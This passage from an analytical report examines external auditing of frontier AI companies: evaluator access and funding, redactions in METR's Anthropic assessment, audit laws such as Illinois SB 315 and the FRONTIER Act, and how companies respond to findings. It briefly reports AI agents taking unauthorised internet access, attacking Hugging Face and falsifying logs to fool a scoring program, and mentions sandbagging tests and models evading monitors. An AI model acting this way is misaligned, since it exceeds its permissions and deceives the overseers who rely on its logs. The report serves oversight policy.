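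Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can run some of its own. It can ask for more access during the audit, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refused to show the results of one type of test, readers would at least know that Transluce hadn't seen them.

#### Who pays

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI provides it with computing power, devices and a temporary workspace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR likewise took no money for its autumn assessment of Anthropic but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Free computing still gives a company some influence over an auditor, though less than a salary would.

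Accenture, a consulting firm, is a paid evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Few organisations could refuse a client investing on that scale. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, enough to buy more than 300 basic audits at Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate for one.

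Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said pooled or government funding would be better, which is close to the Gujarat remedy. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. This seems to conflict with the Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. An unfavourable report on Claude could cost Accenture more than its audit fee.

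#### What the evaluators may publish

Under OpenAI's terms, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal prototype, so a warning about that prototype would have reached OpenAI's overseers but not the public or Hugging Face.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This rule is reasonable because people get things wrong in conversation, and engineers will speak more freely if they don't expect to read their words in a report. But a few staff knew about the message board weeks before their leaders understood it, and an evaluator who heard about it from them would have had to find the logs before publishing anything about it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how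 this limits its conclusions.

#### What happens when they disagree

Transluce takes a dispute over access or redaction first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't resolve it, Transluce can approach the committee directly. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

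This comes close to the contact with the board that the Forum asked for, and it partly makes up for the limits on publication. A warning doesn't need to be public if it reaches someone who can stop the activity and who didn't write the explanation of why it was safe. However, the committee belongs to the organisation being examined. Charnock and colleagues say that, as the practice matures, serious concerns should go to a government body if a company's own overseers have failed to deal with them.

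### The first large report

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before Anthropic announced the embedded programme. METR's team was the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

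METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. A table in the report lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

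The redactions limit what a reader can conclude. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It suggests that scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis. The figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Someone with only these numbers could believe that research has hardly sped up or that its pace has nearly tripled. METR also saw the redacted evidence, but found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

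On the same day, METR published a disagreement with its host, Anthropic, whose August *Risk Report* had assessed the risks of AI automating the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

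In this case, an outside auditor did tell the public that a warning should perhaps have been raised. But the review appeared 113 days after the date it concerns, at a company whose models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR drew on a private version of the *Risk Report* and other confidential data, so it could not have written the review much earlier without earlier access. An evaluator working permanently inside the company should be able to raise the question within days, if only privately.

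### Does this amount to employee-like access?

OpenAI's programme does not give outsiders what Altman promised. Transluce has said that its own access falls short of the pledge, and in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers told NPR that the programme as a whole falls far short. An employee who notices something odd can usually look through neighbouring systems and ask colleagues about it, but an evaluator with six weeks and a list of approved documents has to ask the company under examination for anything more, and the company could refuse.

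Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has retreated from the pledge, because its announcement mentions its commitments under a White House accord but not Altman's promise. He also thinks people should be glad of the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it and it chose credible partners for most of the work. Both judgements seem right. A pilot is a reasonable way to start, and Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader and deeper access. If the second round has the same restrictions, it will be much harder to defend them as the limits of a pilot.

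On paper, Anthropic's terms look closer to its pledge. But METR can stay only as long as Anthropic allows it, an objection Gyges (2026) raised in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* a month before the programme began. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisors after a bad report. Gyges also objected that METR is too small and too close to the people it would be checking.

#### Access and evidence

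Even if an evaluator had full access, readers would learn little from that alone. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, pointed out that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If an evaluator spent four months inside OpenAI and honestly reported finding nothing, readers could not judge that result without knowing how many transcripts the evaluator examined, how they were chosen, and whether the evaluator's methods had found a known problem planted in similar material.

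In AISI's sandbagging game, the blue team had free use of the models in the first phase and still wrongly accused every harmless one. Embedded evaluators could test themselves in a similar way by asking a few of the company's staff to hide harmless but forbidden patterns in the logs. If the evaluators found only 3 of 20 planted patterns, a clean report from them would offer little reassurance.

The size of the audit team matters for the same reason. METR reached a view on one question at Anthropic with half a person-year of work. Six people might do several such studies a year, but they could read only a tiny part of what the company's agents write. They would have to rely on AI tools for the rest, as the investigators of the Hugging Face incident did, and those tools make mistakes.

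#### Closeness

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from the audit. Few people have the skills to test frontier models, and they tend to have trained together, worked for the same companies and gone to the same parties. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI, including work on training methods meant to prevent scheming. This experience makes its staff better at finding faults in OpenAI's training, but may also make them slower to conclude that the whole approach is mistaken.

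The disagreement over Anthropic's threshold counts against the view that METR will only write what its hosts like. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds further evidence against that view, reporting that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration and changed its mind. But Anthropic's leaders already say in public that AI is speeding up their research, so METR needed little courage to agree with them. A finding that embarrassed the company and delayed a profitable model would be a better test of METR's independence.

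Other professions usually rotate auditors to keep them from getting too close to their clients. Rotating AI evaluators would lose a lot of experience, because an evaluator needs weeks to learn a company's systems. The Hugging Face investigators were still correcting basic misunderstandings on their third visit. The Forum recommends hosting several organisations with different backgrounds, which OpenAI has done rather well. This keeps the experience and makes it less likely that all the evaluators will miss the same problems.

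#### Confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some things out of an audit report, such as a description of how a model got past a monitor. A safety argument also supports Anthropic's stated reason for its November redactions, since a public account of how AI speeds up the company's research could help competitors speed up theirs. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all.

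A company can have both safety and commercial reasons to remove the same sentences. A reader cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction, and perhaps the company can't either. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that the company have only a narrowly defined right to redact, and that the evaluator keep editorial control and state whether the missing information is material to the conclusions. METR's November report did state this, but the right to redact was not narrow, because Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public.

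Someone outside the company could also read the full version. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and adds that legislators should want to see METR's unredacted report. They could then judge whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion, and Anthropic's competitors wouldn't see that evidence unless a legislator leaked it.

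## What laws and pledges require, and whether findings lead to action

Almost every audit of a frontier developer up to December 2026 was voluntary. Illinois will require such audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would go further. But a compulsory audit gives early warning only if somebody acts on the result, and there is little public evidence that companies do.

### Who must have an audit, and against what standard

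The table compares an Illinois law, a federal bill, an EU code and a White House accord. Details of the American measures come from Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

| Scheme | Companies covered | Auditor | Frequency | Standard | Publication |
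|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | Trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Independent third party with expertise in frontier safety | Yearly | The Act's duties, including the company's own safety framework | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Same model size; over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Third party with no financial interest in the company | Yearly | The company's own safety framework | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
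| FRONTIER Act, verification (bill) | Same model size; over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Organisation with a federal licence | At least every six months | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | Tied to models, not to the calendar | The code's commitments on assessing and reducing risk | Report to the EU's AI Office; public summary only where needed |
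| White House accord (voluntary) | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | "External auditor or evaluator" | Not fixed | Whether the company's controls work | None promised; reports go to a board committee |

The Illinois law had support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Auditors will mostly check whether a company has followed its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Act lists topics the framework must cover, but the company sets its own danger thresholds, so it could set them very high and pass every audit by sticking to them.

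A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so the first fine could be less than the cost of the audit. The company would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, keeps the compliance audit but would also require the largest developers to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. This organisation could object that a threshold in a company's framework was too high, even if the company had kept to it. But the bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to weigh benefits such as faster medical research against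 a small chance of thousands of deaths, so two competent organisations could reach opposite verdicts.

The bill gives these organisations a reason to be thorough. One that approves a model whose risks turn out to be unacceptable can lose its licence, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Like the "vigilant incentives" of Bova and colleagues, which it resembles, this penalty is weakest for faults that stay hidden for years. The bill also protects licensed organisations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be careful but may persuade more organisations to take on the work.

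LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees in July 2026. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier audits, transparency and incident reports. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this part targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics had already complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier House draft.

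Developers sign the EU code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A signatory agrees to bring in outside evaluators when it assesses a model that poses systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few organisations can do these evaluations. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025.

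The White House accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it morally binding. The companies' leaders signed it on 29 September 2026 without setting any dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" for a board committee to review compliance by that same January date. The auditors may start work a month before the companies have settled the standards for the controls being audited. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

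The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord does leave this gap. Some states are trying to fill it. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures, one to develop audit standards and another to create a register of AI auditors and bar unregistered auditors from the work. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend how to license auditors.

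### Incident reports are a different duty

California and New York rely on companies to publish how they manage risk and to report serious incidents, rather than on audits, which take place whether or not anything has gone wrong. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) singles out independent verification as the important addition in Illinois. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York or Illinois. Illinois also requires them to warn the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

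California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the attack did not trigger the law's reporting duty because the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it is on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage.

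The law has one provision that doesn't require any injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents' known falsifications of their logs were crude and aimed at a scoring program, and would hardly have met this standard. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027.

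A rule that requires reports only after injuries can warn only of later disasters. The FRONTIER Act would instead count any loss of control as a critical safety incident and require a report within 72 hours. An attack like July's would probably qualify, although the bill doesn't define loss of control. The 72 hours would start only when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, and OpenAI took a week to connect the attack with its own agents. If OpenAI had treated the agents' unauthorised internet access in late May as a loss of control and reported it, the government could have learned of it roughly six weeks before the attack.

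### What companies do with findings

The best evidence on whether findings lead to action is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center. Its first author, Stephen Casper, also led the 2024 argument for deeper access. The study covers 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. From the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, the researchers kept 211 that were adverse, rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

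Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding. They found no such response to 154, or 86 per cent.

Companies may have acted on some of the other 86 per cent of warnings. They might have fixed a problem without saying so, as some may have done after the government institutes' pre-launch tests, or announced a fix without crediting the outsider who found the fault. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57 per cent instead of 14. Some findings may also have been mistaken or already out of date.

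But a customer or a regulator can't rely on fixes that nobody has disclosed. An auditor testing the next model also needs to know which faults the developer claims to have fixed, to check whether the fixes work. The study supports the conclusion that in most cases outsiders cannot tell whether a serious warning changed anything. This is worrying, but narrower than what the headline figure might suggest.

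Governments did little better. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings but had taken binding action in only one case. A government report that cites a finding may influence later laws, but it doesn't stop a developer from releasing the model.

### What older annual audits have achieved

New York City has required yearly audits of some hiring software since 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it for bias and post a summary online. The auditor compares selection rates between groups. If the tool selects 40 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75.

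In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audits. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool isn't covered. Neither the researchers nor a job applicant could tell which.

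Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 possible cases. The law also doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, so an employer could post an impact ratio of 0.5 every year and go on using the tool.

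Frontier AI companies should find it harder than employers to decide that an audit law doesn't apply to them. Only a few companies train models on the scale that Illinois covers, and they will have to identify themselves to the state from January 2027. The computing power and revenue that determine coverage are also easier to check than how much a manager relied on a piece of software. But in Illinois, too, an audit may not lead to action. Auditors must recommend improvements where a company has fallen short, but Levi and colleagues mention no duty to adopt them.

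The EU's Digital Services Act deals with this more directly. It requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors' fees may not depend on the result, and a platform may not use the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. If the verdict is not fully positive, the auditor makes recommendations, and the platform has a month to set out how it will follow them or justify not doing so. It must later publish the audit report and its response. This would at least give researchers the public record that Casper's group usually failed to find for AI companies. But a platform can respond to every recommendation without making its service safer.

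The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, has the most complete procedure of any of these schemes for responding to audit findings. A verification organisation would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold an unfavourable one. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the recommendations, and the organisation would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether that was enough. The government could also order a further assessment to check whether the developer had made the changes.

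### When a warning deserves doubt

A company can have good reason to doubt an auditor's warning. Suppose that 1 per cent of models have a certain fault, and that a test catches 90 per cent of faulty models but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. Among 10,000 models, the test would flag 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15 per cent, would be faulty, so a developer would be right to say that a warning from this test is probably a false alarm.

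But ignoring the warning would often be wrong, because it raises the estimated probability of a fault from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. If delaying the release for a month costs $10 million, and a faulty model would do $1 billion of damage, the expected damage from releasing a flagged model is about $154 million. The delay is worth paying for if it gives the developer a good chance of finding and fixing the fault.

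The result depends heavily on how common the fault is. If 20 per cent of models had it, 82 per cent of the models flagged by the same test would have the fault. Jailbreaks are common, and a developer can confirm most reports of one by trying the prompt. An auditor who claims to have found a secret loyalty has a much weaker case, because such faults are presumably rare and the evidence may be only an odd pattern in the model's activations.

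Auditors seldom know any of these numbers. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. A developer may therefore dispute a test's error rates as well as its result. The auditor may have no good answer unless someone has tried the test in an auditing game that included sound models.

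#### Follow-up tests

A second test can settle many of these doubts. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it will flag 81 of the 90 faulty models again but only about 25 of the 495 sound ones, so about 77 per cent of the models that fail both tests will be faulty. But counting only models that fail both tests as faulty misses 19 of the 100 faulty models, compared with 10 for the first test alone, so a developer should not treat a pass on the second test as proof that the first was wrong.

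Errors in two tests are often related. In AISI's sandbagging game, repeating the deception probes would have produced the same false alarm about the harmless model Baobab, and fine-tuning, a quite different test, also wrongly flagged it. The auditor should therefore follow up with a different method where possible, and run that method on comparable models known to be sound to see how often they fail.

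Follow-up also uses up lead time. A developer could take easy precautions after the first warning, such as closer monitoring or a smaller release, and wait for a second warning before taking more burdensome ones.

### Agreeing on the response beforehand

People can agree more easily on a danger threshold, and on how to respond to a warning, before they know which model will trigger it. In the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a model that crosses a capability threshold needs safeguards, and the developer then evaluates whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

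A useful agreement would also name the follow-up test, set a deadline for it and specify what happens if the result is still unclear by then. For example, a developer might agree to hold back any model that scores above 60 per cent on a test of its ability to help with biological weapons, while a second team spends three weeks testing it with new questions. If the second team couldn't clear the model, the developer would have to strengthen its filters before release. Without such a default, a company could avoid holding back a model by prolonging the dispute over its results.

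Whether companies may release a model by default determines who has to prove their case. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because they let companies carry on until an outsider shows that a particular system is dangerous. In the example of 10,000 models, a rule that holds back every flagged model delays 495 sound ones to stop 90 faulty ones. A rule that allows release until somebody proves the fault avoids delaying the 495 but releases many of the 90. The stricter rule makes sense for a fault that could kill thousands of people, but would be excessive for one that makes a chatbot a little too flattering.

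The FRONTIER Act mostly leaves the burden of proof with the government. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but would have to show that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk and defend the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. These limits protect companies from arbitrary orders, but a slow-growing danger, the kind repeated audits detect best, might not count as imminent until little time was left to act.

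Thresholds don't end all disagreement either, as METR's difference with Anthropic over the company's early warning threshold shows.

### Whom to tell, and how much

An auditor can often warn a regulator sooner and in more detail than it can warn the public. A confidential report can describe exactly how to bypass a safeguard without helping criminals, and nobody has to negotiate redactions first. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. It would not need the developer's permission, and the duty would also cover models the developer uses only internally.

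The drawback is that outsiders can't see whether the regulator did anything. The US government already reviews frontier models under a voluntary framework, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In a September letter that ARI (2026) released, a coalition of advocates asked the President to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what the reviewers look for or what happens after a bad result. If only the government and the developer know that a model is dangerous, the people it might harm also can't protect themselves.

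In Illinois, the company publishes a redacted copy of its own audit. The FRONTIER Act would allow redactions of verification reports only for listed reasons, including trade secrets, security and privacy, and the published version would have to describe and justify them. This right to redact is much narrower than the one Anthropic had over METR's November report. Federal or participating state officials who thought a redaction went too far could ask the Commerce Department to review it, and the department could read the full report before ruling. A journalist or a customer could not request a review, and the reports held by the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

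Companies could avoid some of this conflict by disclosing the existence of a warning separately from its technical details. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they describe it publicly. An AI auditor could immediately announce that it had reported a serious problem, then later publish when the company responded and whether a retest had confirmed the fix. Attackers would learn little from these announcements, and the Belfer Center researchers could have used them to count private repairs that they had no way to observe.
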